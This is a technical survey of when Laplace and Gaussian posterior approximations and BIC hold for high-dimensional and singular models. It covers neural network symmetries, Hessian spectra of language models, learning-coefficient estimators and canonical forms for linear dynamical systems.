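Some models with d parameters need more than d² observations. *Finite Sample Bernstein* (2013), by Panov and Spokoiny, divides n Poisson counts into d equal groups, each with its own rate, and sets every true rate to 1/d. The parameters are the log rates. The expected number of events in each group is then only n/d², which is also the curvature of the log-likelihood in that group's log rate.

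With the paper's exponential prior on the rates, the posterior mean of each log rate exceeds the maximum likelihood estimate by about d²/(2n). Averaging over groups leaves this shift unchanged but reduces the standard deviation to √(d/n), so the shift is about ½√(d³/n) standard deviations. With 10,000 groups and n = 10¹², the expected number of events in each group is 10,000 and each group's posterior is very close to Gaussian, but the posterior mean of the average log rate is still about half a standard deviation above the maximum likelihood estimate. Panov and Spokoiny prove that the requirement of more than d³ observations cannot be relaxed here, and confirm it numerically with 10,000 groups.

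In *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem*, Lee, Choi and Chae (2025) describe the smallest eigenvalue of the full log-likelihood's Hessian as an effective sample size. In the Poisson example, it is n/d², not n. They list the current status model, in which each observation reveals only whether an event has happened yet, as another case where the best available theorem requires more than d³ observations. No one has proved that this requirement is necessary, but the corresponding theory for maximum likelihood suggests that it is.

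Their own theorem concerns learning from batches, where a Gaussian replaces the posterior after each batch and becomes the next prior. For logistic regression with d coefficients and n observations per batch, the accumulated error is at most of order √(d³/n), up to logarithmic factors. With 10 coefficients, d³ is 1,000, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for batches of 100, however many there are. They conjecture that the method fails when each batch contains a single observation.

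In some problems the posterior never concentrates. *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (Lee, Deb and Mukherjee, 2025) gives the example of n observations from N(h/√n, 1). The likelihood for h has width 1 at every n, so the prior on h always matters. In the paper's regression setting, sums over many coefficients can still have a Gaussian limit, but its centre and variance depend on the prior.

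### Effective dimension

A strong Gaussian prior can reduce the amount of data needed. In a direction where the prior outweighs the data, the posterior is close to the prior and therefore close to Gaussian. Spokoiny (2023) used this to replace the dimension d with an effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data outweigh the prior. The resulting bound is proportional to the effective dimension to the power 3/2.

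Katsevich and Spokoiny reduce the power to 1 and let the user choose a matrix that determines how length is measured in each direction. Giving more weight to prior-dominated directions makes the scaled third derivative smaller but the effective dimension larger. The earlier bounds of Katsevich and of Kasprzak and colleagues correspond to two fixed choices of this matrix, and an intermediate choice can give a much better bound.

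The paper applies its analysis to recovering a function from n noisy measurements of a smoothed version of it, as in emission tomography. The unknowns are d coefficients in a basis of increasingly fine waves. Smoothing reduces the information about coefficient k to about n/k^(2β), and the prior contributes k^(2γ). With β = 1, γ = 2 and a million measurements, the two are equal at k = 10. The error bound is then an unspecified constant times about n^(−0.23), or 0.04, no matter how large d is. The paper assumes without proof that the fitted signal stays bounded as n and d grow.

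This bound measures only how close the Laplace approximation is to the posterior. A small value does not justify BIC, as the earlier N(a + b, 1) example showed.

### The marginal likelihood beyond d² observations

Without a Gaussian posterior, we can still compute the free energy accurately. Katsevich and Katsevich (2026), in *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold*, prove that for any fixed L,

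F_n = Laplace approximation − b₁/n − … − b_(L−1)/n^(L−1) + O(d^(L+1)/n^L),

where b_k is at most of order d^(k+1). They assume a single minimum with an invertible Hessian, bounded scaled derivatives up to order 2L + 2 near it, and a loss that grows at least logarithmically far away. (There are extra factors of log n if d is smaller than log n.)

The error is of order d²/n without corrections and d³/n² with one correction. If d = n^0.6, the uncorrected error grows like n^0.2, while the corrected error shrinks like n^(−0.2). With enough corrections, the error shrinks for d = n^a with any fixed a < 1, but not for d = n.

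The first coefficient follows from the calculation of E[T(u)²] above. If the negative log posterior divided by n replaces L_n, and Q_ijkl are its fourth derivatives in the rescaled coordinates, then

b₁ = (1/12) Σ T_ijk² + (1/8)|t|² − (1/8) Σ Q_iijj.

In the regression example, b₁ is d²/4 + d/2 + 1/6. With d = 50 coefficients, the correction reduces the free energy error from 0.66 to 0.011, and nearly all of the remaining error is a term d³/(12n²). In the earlier coin example, the correction reduces the error at 20 flips from 0.033 to 0.001.

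The expansion must be of the logarithm of the integral, because the ratio of the exact integral to its Laplace approximation is the exponential of a quantity of order d²/n. When that quantity is large, adding a few correction terms to the approximation does not help, but multiplying it by exp(b₁/n) does. The paper proves the result by changing variables so that the exponent becomes almost exactly quadratic. The change of volume adds a term of order d to the exponent, which is small compared with n.

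Similar polynomial maps turn Gaussian draws into approximate posterior draws. The simplest uses third derivatives and has a total variation error of order d²/n, compared with d/√n for the Laplace approximation.

BIC is less accurate than the Laplace approximation, because the terms it omits usually grow in proportion to the number of parameters d. For 100 coins, each flipped 200 times with a 0.7 chance of heads, BIC's error is about 13.5, while the Laplace error is about 0.34.

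### The 1/n rate is tight

For fixed d, the relative error of the Laplace approximation to Z_n is at most of order 1/n under standard conditions. *On the Tightness of the Laplace Approximation for Statistical Inference* (Bilodeau, Tang and Stringer, 2022) proves that no general theorem can improve this rate without excluding very simple models. For coin flips with a uniform prior on the probability of heads and a true probability between 0.25 and 0.75, the relative error is at least 1/(26n) for all large n, with probability one. For a multinomial model with any fixed number of categories, it is at least 1/(5n).

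The error can be smaller in individual cases. With a Gaussian likelihood and a Gaussian prior, there is no error. For the coin, Stirling's formula shows that the 1/n term vanishes when the probability of heads is about 0.084. The term is never zero in the log-odds coordinates that the multinomial theorem uses.

### Bounds that can be computed from the data

Most of the bounds above contain unknown constants. Kasprzak and colleagues give one with none. In a slightly simplified form, it is

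√3 tr(H⁻¹) M / (4√(n(κ − δM))) + A n^(d/2) e^(−ng) + a Gaussian tail.

Here H is the Hessian of the negative log posterior per observation at the mode, κ is its smallest eigenvalue, and M bounds the third derivatives within distance δ of the mode. The constant A depends on the prior and the Hessian. The number g is the gap in L_n between ŵ and the region outside the ball, as in condition 7. The bound requires κ > δM and a unique mode, but not a log-concave posterior or a correct model.

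The second term requires g to exceed about (d + 1) log n/(2n). With 1,000 observations, this threshold is 0.02 for d = 5 parameters and 0.18 for d = 50, so the requirement on the loss far from the mode becomes much stricter as d grows.

The paper also bounds the errors in the posterior mean and covariance, because a small total variation distance does not guarantee a small difference in means. For example, moving a probability of 0.001 by a distance of 1,000 changes the mean by 1 but changes the distribution by at most 0.001 in total variation.

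In one experiment, the outcomes came from a logistic regression with five coefficients, all equal to 1, and independent standard Gaussian inputs. The prior was a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, so the posterior was not log-concave. The bound on the error in the mean fell below the size of the mean itself at about 1,300 observations, and the bound for the covariance fell below the size of the covariance at about 3,000. The actual errors may be much smaller than these bounds. In a one-parameter Poisson model fitted to exponential data, where the exact answer is available, the bounds came close to the true errors above about 250 observations.

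Finding M takes most of the computing time. Evaluating the logistic bounds at 50 sample sizes on a laptop took about 9 minutes with three coefficients, 35 with five and 505 with nine. The software used a general-purpose global optimiser, which can miss the maximum, and then the result is not a guaranteed bound. A grid search with a bound on the fourth derivatives avoids this problem but is even slower.

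Dehaene (2019), in *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem*, proposes a diagnostic for log-concave posteriors that takes much less computation. It is half the variance, over draws from the Laplace approximation, of the log posterior density minus the log Gaussian density. This approximates the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the Gaussian to the posterior. The normalising constants can be ignored because they do not affect the variance.

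For the regression with 50 coefficients and 1,000 observations, the formula gives 0.68, close to the exact divergence of 0.69, even though Dehaene's theorem does not cover this posterior, which is not log-concave. Total variation is at most the square root of half the divergence, which is about 0.58 here.

### A procedure for a fitted model

1. **Choose coordinates and find the mode.** Use parameters that range over the whole real line, such as log variances and log-odds. A Gaussian for a probability puts some mass outside [0, 1], where the log posterior is minus infinity and Dehaene's variance is infinite. Start the optimiser from many points.
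2. **Compute the Hessians.** Check the smallest eigenvalue of the log-likelihood's Hessian with and without the prior, as for condition 4. If it is zero or within its sampling error, the bounds for regular models do not justify BIC.
3. **Estimate the cubic error.** Draw standard Gaussian vectors u. For each one, take the third derivative of the negative log posterior along the line from the mode in the direction K^(−1/2)u, where K is the full Hessian there, not divided by n. The average absolute value divided by 12 estimates the total variation error. It gives 0.45 for the regression with 50 coefficients.
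4. **Compute Dehaene's variance from the same draws.** If it implies a much larger error than step 3, higher derivatives matter.
5. **Choose a bound.** The table lists the main options.

| Situation | Result | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Few parameters, and a guarantee is necessary | Kasprzak and colleagues | A number computed from the data |
| Many parameters, all well determined by the data | Katsevich and Spokoiny | τd/√n plus the outside mass |
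| Many parameters determined mainly by a Gaussian prior | Katsevich and Spokoiny | The same, with an effective dimension |
| Only the marginal likelihood matters, and n is much larger than d | Katsevich and Katsevich | d²/n, or d³/n² with one correction |

6. **Compare with sampling if the estimated error is above about 0.05.** At that level, a nominal 95 percent interval may contain only 90 percent of the posterior. Sampling is also advisable when the posterior has heavy tails or may have several modes, because draws from one Gaussian cannot reveal a distant mode. For well-separated modes, *Multi-modal Laplace-based sampling* (2026) gives explicit error bounds for an approximation with a separate region around each mode. Start the sampler from several of the modes found in step 1, and compare means, standard deviations and the endpoints of the intervals that will be reported.

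## Applying the checks to neural networks and mixture models

The error bounds in the last section assume one mode and an invertible Hessian. Whether a neural network or a mixture meets those assumptions depends partly on its architecture and partly on whether all its units are needed to represent the true distribution. In the regression networks below, the output f(x) is the predicted mean and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. In the realisable case, J is then the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ.

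### Sign and permutation copies in a tanh network

A tanh network with one hidden layer of H units computes

f(x) = c + Σ vⱼ tanh(uⱼᵀx + bⱼ).

Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of vⱼ, uⱼ and bⱼ together leaves f unchanged, as does exchanging two units. Up to 2^H H! parameters can therefore give the same function, or about 3.7 billion for H = 10. Sussmann proved in 1992 that no others do if the network has no removable unit.

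These copies alone are harmless because, like the two copies in a Gaussian mixture, they are isolated points and do not make J singular. If the prior has the same symmetry, as independent zero-mean Gaussians do, the free energy is lower than the Laplace value for a single copy by log(2^H H!). For ten units, this difference is 22.0 at every n, whereas the BIC penalty for a ten-unit network with one input (31 parameters) is already 107 at n = 1,000.

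The copies are separate points only if no network with fewer units can compute the same function. If two units have the same incoming weights and bias, the function depends on their output weights only through the sum, so the copies lie on a continuous line of optima.

### Rescaling in ReLU networks

A ReLU unit contributes v max(uᵀx + b, 0). Multiplying u and b by any s > 0 and dividing v by s leaves this contribution unchanged, so for any q, L is constant along a curve of parameters. At a minimum of L, the direction of this curve, (u, b, −v), is an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue zero. Each unit has its own parameters, so these directions are linearly independent, and J has at least one zero eigenvalue for every active unit.

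A network with 10 inputs and 20 units has 241 parameters: 200 incoming weights, 20 biases, 20 output weights and one output offset. At least 20 directions are flat. In the realisable case, exactly 20 are flat if the inputs have a positive density everywhere, all output weights are nonzero and no two units switch on at the same hyperplane. This is because crossing one unit's hyperplane changes only that unit's derivatives, so no linear relation among the derivatives can involve several units. A unit that is off for every possible input adds more flat directions, because all 12 of its parameters are free.

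With 20 flat directions, the free energy grows like (221/2) log n. BIC counts all 241 parameters, so it overstates the free energy by 10 log n, or about 115 at n = 100,000. Fixing the length of each vector (u, b) at 1 removes the redundancy and leaves 221 parameters, provided the prior changes to match.

### A Fisher matrix that loses rank

Sigmoid units have no such scaling, but they can still be redundant. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, compare the logistic model σ(α + βx), where σ(z) = eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ), with the smallest network that contains it:

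f(x) = γ + δσ(α + βx).

The gradient of the logistic model is (σ′, xσ′), and the gradient of the network is (δσ′, δxσ′, 1, σ). At β = 0, both σ and σ′ are constants, so three of the network's four derivatives are multiples of one another. Take α = β = γ = 0 and δ = 1, with inputs of mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient is (1/4, x/4, 1, 1/2), which gives this Fisher matrix:

| | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
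| α | 1/16 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| β | 0 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| γ | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| δ | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The network's matrix has eigenvalues 21/16, 1/16, 0 and 0, so it is not invertible. Its top left block is the logistic model's matrix at the same point, which is invertible. The network's output at this point is the constant ½, and it is also ½ at δ = 0 and γ = ½ for any α and β, so Condition 1 fails as well.

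Chatterjee and Sudijono prove two theorems based on this contrast. One applies to feedforward networks with sigmoid-type units and a linear output layer, when the input X has a density. If the mean of Y depends on X, the best such network has a smaller mean squared error than the best constant. The proof shows that the indicator of some half-space of inputs is correlated with Y. A steep sigmoid approximates this indicator, and the output layer scales and shifts it to fit Y. The result also holds for ReLU networks with at least two units in the last hidden layer, even if X has no density.

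The other theorem concerns smooth d-parameter models that contain a constant function at some parameter w0. It assumes that the Fisher matrix at w0 is invertible, that functions close to the constant have parameters close to w0, that second derivatives have a square-integrable bound near w0, and that there are more than d + 1 possible inputs. Under these assumptions, the constant is the model's best fit to some nonconstant relationship Y = g(X).

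To see why, let g be the constant plus a small multiple ε of a function orthogonal to 1 and to all d partial derivatives at w0. Moving the parameter by a small distance t can reduce the error only by order εt², because the first-order gain is zero. The same move also adds at least a multiple of t² to the error, because the Fisher matrix is invertible. For small ε, the increase is larger than the reduction. In the logistic case, g can be a small even function of a Gaussian input, such as one that makes Y slightly more likely to be 1 at both extremes. The four-parameter network can improve on the constant by placing a small step at one extreme.

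The theorems together imply that a network of this kind cannot satisfy all the assumptions of the second theorem when the true function is constant and so needs no hidden units. But the Fisher matrix may well be invertible at the optimum for a more complex true function.

### Fukumizu's irreducibility condition

Fukumizu showed in 1996 that a tanh or sigmoid network with one hidden layer has a positive definite Fisher matrix if the network is irreducible and the input density is continuous and positive. A network is irreducible if removing any unit, or merging any two into one, would change its function. A network can fail to be irreducible in three ways, and counting dependent derivatives gives the number of zero eigenvalues each one causes. The counts below are for ten inputs and a network that is otherwise irreducible.

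| Violation | Dependent derivatives | Zero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| A unit's output weight is zero | Those for its incoming weights and bias vanish | 11 |
| A unit's incoming weights are all zero | Those for its bias and output weight duplicate the offset's | 2 |
| Two units have equal or opposite incoming weights and biases | One unit's are multiples of the other's | 12 |

The four-parameter network at β = 0 is an example of the second row. If β and δ are both nonzero, the network is irreducible and its Fisher matrix is invertible.

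If q is a tanh network that needs exactly H hidden units, fitting H units gives a regular problem, apart from the symmetric copies of the true parameter, while fitting H + 1 units gives a singular one.

### Convergence when the weights have no bounds

Tanh networks pass the convergence check if the weights are bounded and the inputs and outputs have finite second moments, because L_n then converges uniformly and ŵ approaches the optimal set. Without bounds on the weights, an optimum may not exist. For example, if the true mean jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0, tanh(ux) approaches it as u grows but never equals it. Bounding u restores the optimum but places it on the boundary, so condition 2 fails. The fitted function can also converge while the output weights diverge. With two units, (tanh(ux + h) − tanh(ux))/h converges to the derivative tanh′(ux) as h → 0, but the output weights ±1/h grow without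 bound.

*Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models* (2010) reports Fukumizu's finding that, with unbounded weights, the likelihood ratio statistic for a redundant unit can grow at least as fast as log n, whereas in the regular case it has a chi-squared limit. In *Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons*, Rynkiewicz (2008) proves that under suitable conditions the statistic stays bounded in probability and BIC selects the right number of units in large samples. Although BIC is inaccurate as an approximation to the free energy of the larger networks, it still selects correctly because any penalty that grows with n eventually exceeds a bounded gain in fit.

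### A two-component mixture fitted to one component

Return to the mixture with weight 1 − a on N(0, 1) and weight a on N(b, 1), and let q be N(0, 1). The optimal set is the pair of lines a = 0 and b = 0. On the line a = 0, the score for b is zero and the score for a is exp(bx − b²/2) − 1. On the line b = 0, the score for a is zero and the score for b is ax. The Fisher matrices are therefore

diag(exp(b²) − 1, 0) on a = 0 and diag(0, a²) on b = 0.

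Each has rank 1 except where the lines cross, where the whole matrix is zero.

Near the crossing, the excess loss is about a²b²/2, because it depends mainly on the mixture's mean, ab. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses the loss a²b² on the square [−1, 1]² to illustrate how many parameter values fit almost perfectly. The region where a²b² is below 0.0001 has area 0.22, compared with 0.0003 for the regular loss a² + b².

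If both centres are free, a further problem appears. With equal weights and centres at −t and t, the mixture has the right mean, and its variance exceeds 1 by only t². The excess loss is about t⁴/4. At n = 10,000, the expected difference in log-likelihood reaches 1 only when t is about 0.14, although the same sample determines the mean to within about 0.01. (If the variances are free too, the likelihood is unbounded.)

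As before, these problems disappear when q has two distinct components with unit variance and positive weight.

### When the model is too simple for the truth

Real data rarely come from a small network or mixture, so the misspecified case matters more in practice. Watanabe's rule of thumb is that q is regular for a model too simple to represent it, but this rule has several kinds of exception.

For sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, Chatterjee and Sudijono's half-space lemma supports much of the check. If the best network had a removable unit, we could free that unit without changing the function. Since the true mean lies outside the model, the remaining error depends on x, so it is correlated with the indicator of some half-space. Giving the freed unit a steep slope at that half-space's boundary and a small output weight would reduce the loss, which contradicts optimality. An optimum,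 if one exists, is therefore irreducible, and the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ is invertible by Fukumizu's condition. J must still be checked, because it also contains the residual term that Gauss-Newton omits. The argument also doesn't rule out ties, as in the earlier single-sigmoid example.

The argument does not carry over to mixtures. For example, a mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians with free centres cannot equal q = N(0, ½), the distribution of the data. Each component already has more variance than q, and separating the centres adds more, so the best fit is N(0, 1). The second component is then redundant, which makes q singular for the model.

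If q is instead N(0, 1.01), the rule holds but has little practical use. The best fit has equal weights and centres near −0.1 and 0.1, and J is positive definite there. Changing the weight while preserving the mean and variance affects the fit mainly through skewness, and the curvature in that direction is only about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. Estimating the weight to within 0.1 would take about 37 million observations. With fewer observations, the posterior for the weight is far from Gaussian, much as in a singular problem.

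ReLU networks violate the rule for every q because of rescaling. Transformers, the networks behind language models, also violate it. Each attention head in a transformer multiplies its input by a value matrix V and the result by an output matrix O, and only the product OV affects the function. Replacing V by AV and O by OA⁻¹ leaves this product unchanged for any invertible matrix A, so a head with 64 dimensions has 64², or 4,096, flat directions.

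### Exact zeros, small eigenvalues and the stopping point

These symmetries apply at every minimum, so we can determine from them whether condition 4 holds, without any measurement. A spectrum computed from a trained network is harder to interpret.

A small eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix is hard to tell from zero. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) separates "sloppy" directions, where the Fisher information is small but positive, from "dead" ones, where it vanishes as the parameter approaches a singular point. If the excess loss rises as t^(2k) at distance t from that point, the information in the dead direction shrinks as t^(2k−2). The earlier model N(w³, 1) follows this rule, with k = 3 and information 9w⁴. This rate cannot be estimated from the spectrum at a single parameter value.

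Another difficulty is that training rarely stops at a minimum of L. Differentiating L twice along the ReLU rescaling curve shows that the Hessian's curvature in the direction (u, b, −v) is

−2v ∂L/∂v.

This is zero only when the gradient term is zero. If training uses weight decay, a penalty of (η/2)|w|² on the loss, and stops at a minimum of the penalised loss, then ∂L/∂v = −ηv and the curvature of L is 2ηv². The rescaling direction then looks curved, although moving along the rescaling curve does not change L. If training stops early, the curvature can also be negative. The matrix E[∇f ∇fᵀ] avoids this problem because ∇f is orthogonal to the rescaling direction at every parameter and every input. It is therefore more reliable than the Hessian for finding exact symmetries.

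### Hessian spectra of language models

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed measurement so far in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They trained a transformer with 168 million parameters on 3 billion tokens of web text, using batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024. They estimated the spectra of the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix at 10, 50 and 100 percent of training with the Lanczos method, which needs only matrix-vector products. Each run used 1,200 such products, computed over 10 million tokens, and could resolve eigenvalues about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest.

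The spectra have no gap separating zero eigenvalues from the rest. In the tail, the i-th eigenvalue falls roughly as i^(−0.96) for the Gauss-Newton matrix and i^(−0.65) for the Hessian. These power laws fit best from about the 100,000th to the 10 millionth eigenvalue, and over 90 percent of the directions lie beyond that range. The network has 12 layers of 16 heads with 64 dimensions each. If every head has its own value and output matrices, symmetry alone gives the Gauss-Newton matrix 786,432 eigenvalues that are exactly zero, but they can't be distinguished in the measured curve.

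With a fixed Gaussian prior, n observations determine the directions whose eigenvalues exceed a multiple of 1/n. When the exponent is near 1, the number of such directions in this range grows almost in proportion to n. Both the regular asymptotic formula and its singular generalisation require that number to level off.

The Hessian also had negative eigenvalues at the checkpoints, so none of them was a minimum. Even so, starting 90 percent of the way through training, a quadratic approximation of the loss predicted the decrease in loss to within 10 percent over a further 8.4 to 10 percent of the token budget. Starting from the halfway point, it was that accurate over at most 1.9 percent of the budget. These results support quadratic models of late training over short distances, which is a much weaker claim than that the posterior is Gaussian.

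In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) computed Hessian eigenvalues for a much larger model, OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. They found very large negative eigenvalues on Wikipedia text and interpreted them as a sign that the model had not memorised it. They used only 10 Lanczos steps, which by the rule of thumb in Meterez and colleagues' paper is enough to resolve eigenvalues down to about a hundredth of the largest, so their results can't show whether any eigenvalues are zero. The loss on Wikipedia text is also not the loss that OpenAI minimised, and a minimum of one loss need not be a minimum of another.

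In their tests on smaller models, they approximated each Hessian-vector product by the difference between gradients at two nearby parameters, and the results depended on the step size. For Pythia-160M, an open language model, clear outliers appeared in the spectrum only for step sizes between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix. In a 0.6-billion-parameter model, ignoring the curvature between layers gave a mean relative error of 0.94 in these products. Checking each layer's Hessian separately is therefore not enough, since a flat direction can involve several layers.

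### Estimated local learning coefficients

An alternative to computing eigenvalues is to estimate the volume of parameter space near a trained network that fits almost as well. This volume shrinks like ε^λ, up to logarithmic factors, as the permitted excess loss ε goes to zero, and the exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient. It equals half the rank of the Fisher matrix when that rank is constant nearby. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) proposed an estimator of λ for large networks. The estimator draws parameters from a posterior confined to the neighbourhood of the trained ones, averages their excess loss, and multiplies the average by the inverse temperature τ (the sample size times the power to which the likelihood is raised).

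Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the value this procedure would return for an exactly quadratic loss with curvatures μᵢ, if a Gaussian of standard deviation r confines the draws:

½ Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ).

A direction adds nearly ½ to the estimate if its curvature is far above 1/(τr²), a threshold that the user chooses, and nearly 0 if its curvature is far below. The estimate is therefore about half the number of eigenvalues above the threshold, and small eigenvalues count as zero.

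Polynomial regression shows the effect. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that polynomial models on bounded inputs seem more singular than expected, and attributes this to singularities that the bounded domain creates. But a nonzero polynomial has finitely many roots, so its coefficients remain identifiable on any interval and J is invertible. Small eigenvalues are a more likely explanation. For a polynomial of degree 4 with inputs uniform on [0, 1], the eigenvalues of J range from 1.57 down to 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, and the true coefficient is 2.5. The formula gives:

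| τr² | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.38 |
| 100,000,000 | 2.50 |

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) compares the estimator's results with theoretical values for deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices without any activation function, and finds close agreement up to 100 million parameters. However, the estimates depend on the estimator's settings. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), a calibrated run on a small network gave 116.7 ± 2.2, while settings carried over without recalibration gave 157 ± 57. Restricting the sampler to one inactive unit gave a negative estimate. A learning coefficient cannot be negative, so the sampler's draws must have had a lower average loss than their starting point.

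Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derive a formula for λ in a nonlinear network whose units square their inputs. Rescaling leaves one flat direction per unit, as with ReLU. For K units, d inputs and p outputs, a generic optimum has λ = K(d + p − 1)/2, provided the network is too small to represent every quadratic function. They train such networks to add two numbers modulo p, with d = 2p. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896, compared with 81,408 for half the number of parameters. The estimates of λ grew linearly with both p and K, as predicted. This supports the scaling but does not confirm the constant, and a solution that uses fewer distinct units would have a lower λ.

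The true learning coefficients of large language models are unknown. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated them for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and compared the estimates with how far each model could be compressed before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with larger estimates were generally harder to compress. When the models were compressed by storing weights with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This is independent evidence that the estimates track complexity, but compression also has a loss tolerance, so, like the estimates, it cannot distinguish zero eigenvalues from small ones.

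Ji and colleagues doubt that standard sampler settings measure local geometry at the scale of Pythia-1B. They studied 154 checkpoints of the model on a bracket-matching task, treating each of its 128 attention heads and 16 feedforward blocks as a separate component. Under the usual confinement, the sampler moved weights by several times their own size and changed the model's predictions. When it was confined tightly enough to preserve the predictions, its draws reflected only the prior. Their alternative computes the Fisher spectrum of each component and samples only where predictions barely change. Changes in the trace of a component's Fisher matrix between checkpoints tracked changes in how much the component mattered to the task (median partial rank correlation 0.51), although much of this relationship was a trend common to the whole model.

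They also measure loss as the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes the checkpoint an exact minimum. Their spectra therefore show how redundant the parameters are at the checkpoint, but not whether it minimises the expected loss on real text.

### Which optimum training reaches

The conditions concern the global minimiser of L, but all these measurements describe the particular point that training reached. Across 100 random seeds, Cullen and colleagues' networks had almost perfect training accuracy early on, while their accuracy on held-out sums stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. During that rise the estimated coefficient fell, although training accuracy barely changed. After both accuracies had levelled off, the coefficient kept falling while the trace of the Hessian began to rise. Two checkpoints with nearly perfect training accuracy can therefore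 have different local geometry, and curvature and volume can change in opposite directions.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. It models noisy training as a random process along the set of minimisers and finds that the process is pulled towards the more singular parts of the set, extremely strongly when close to them. If ordinary training behaves like this, it would tend to end at points where the regular formulas fail, even when most of the set is less singular. The analysis requires an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks. Levine also lists as a central open question whether the Bayesian theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

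## What to do when a condition fails

When condition 1 or 4 fails, the best remedy depends mostly on why it fails. One option is to reparameterize the model so that only one parameter value gives each distribution. Another is to keep the parameters but report only quantities, such as predictions, that are the same for all parameter values giving the same distribution. If the problem is still singular, one can use Watanabe's expansions, which require neither a unique optimum nor an invertible Hessian.

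### One representative for each distribution

Putting the centres of a mixture in order is a small example of the first option. A larger one comes from control engineering, where a linear dynamical system has a hidden state x_t with s components, a known input u_t and an output y_t:

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t

y_t = C x_t + D u_t + z_t

Here w_t and z_t are Gaussian noise, and the aim is to learn the four matrices from n time steps. The state is hidden, so its coordinates are arbitrary. For any invertible matrix T, replacing A, B and C by T⁻¹AT, T⁻¹B and CT leaves the distribution of the outputs unchanged, provided the covariances of w_t and the initial state change to match.

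Suppose there is one state, which starts at zero, and w_t = 0. Writing a, b, c and d for the four numbers,

y_t = d u_t + bc (u_{t−1} + a u_{t−2} + a² u_{t−3} + …) + z_t.

The likelihood depends on b and c only through their product bc, so the scores for b and c are multiples of each other. The Fisher matrix is therefore singular at every parameter value, and the posterior concentrates on the curve bc = constant instead of at a point. Bryutkin, Levine and colleagues (2025) prove in *Canonical Bayesian Linear System Identification* that this standard form can't satisfy a Bernstein-von Mises theorem.

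A canonical form replaces the full parameterization of the state-space model. For one input and one output, B becomes (0, …, 0, 1)ᵀ, and all rows of A except the last contain fixed zeros and ones. The last row of A holds the coefficients of its characteristic polynomial with their signs reversed, and C and D stay free. This leaves 2s + 1 parameters instead of s² + 2s + 1. The difference, s², is the number of entries in T, the matrix that changes the basis of the state. With eight states, the count falls from 81 to 17. In the one-state example, the canonical form sets b = 1.

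In canonical form, the posterior becomes Gaussian, with covariance equal to the inverse Fisher information. The theorem assumes known noise covariances, a true system that needs exactly s states, and standard regularity conditions on the likelihood and prior. The inputs must also vary enough. The condition in the main text is that the long-run autocovariance matrix of s successive inputs is positive definite, which is too weak without process noise. For s = 1, a constant input of 1 satisfies this condition, but the output settles at c/(1 − a) + d plus noise, and that single value can't determine a, c and d. The simulations use random inputs, which avoid the problem.

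In 20 random two-state systems, with 50 to 1,250 time steps, a Monte Carlo sampler produced far more effective draws per second in canonical form than in standard form. The advantage tended to grow with the number of steps, reaching nearly a factor of 1,000. At 400 steps, the canonical posterior had one mode and looked roughly Gaussian, while the standard one had several modes and strong correlations. In a separate test without process noise, the posterior contours approached the ellipse predicted by the Fisher information as the number of steps rose from 105 to 495.

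The factor of 1,000 probably overstates what the change of coordinates achieves in general. The two forms had different priors by default, and only the canonical form's prior excluded unstable systems. Bryutkin and colleagues also rejected systems that were close to having a redundant state. When they built one, sampling in canonical form was slower.

The canonical form also needs its own prior. Some useful priors are easy to state in this form, such as one that allows only stable systems, but a flat prior is still an assumption. For two states, the stable coefficient pairs form a triangle of area 4. The pairs with complex eigenvalues, which produce damped oscillations, cover an area of 8/3, so a uniform prior gives them a probability of 2/3. (The paper's lemma has the proportions reversed.) With several inputs and outputs, there are many canonical forms, and choosing among them requires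 knowing more about the system's structure.

The most serious limitation is the assumption about the number of states. If the true system in the one-state example has no delayed response, then c = 0, a has no effect, and the Fisher matrix is singular even in canonical form. Bryutkin and colleagues leave the number of states to a separate comparison of marginal likelihoods, but the models with too many states in that comparison are singular.

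The same limitation appears in matrix factorisation. Let the mean of an 8 × 8 data matrix be AB, where A is 8 × H and B is H × 8. Inserting an invertible H × H matrix and its inverse between A and B leaves AB unchanged, so H² of the 16H parameters are redundant and 16H − H² remain. Suppose the true mean has rank 2. For H = 2, the learning coefficient is 14, which is half of the 28 remaining parameters. For H = 6, it is 24, which is less than 30, half of the 60 remaining parameters.

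*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* proves a general version for networks with polynomial activations. If the architecture's symmetries account for all the flat directions at every optimal parameter, the learning coefficient is half the number of parameters left after removing those symmetries. If the rank is lower at an interior optimum that uses the whole architecture, the coefficient is smaller and removing symmetries is not enough, just as changing coordinates did not help in the N(w³, 1) example.

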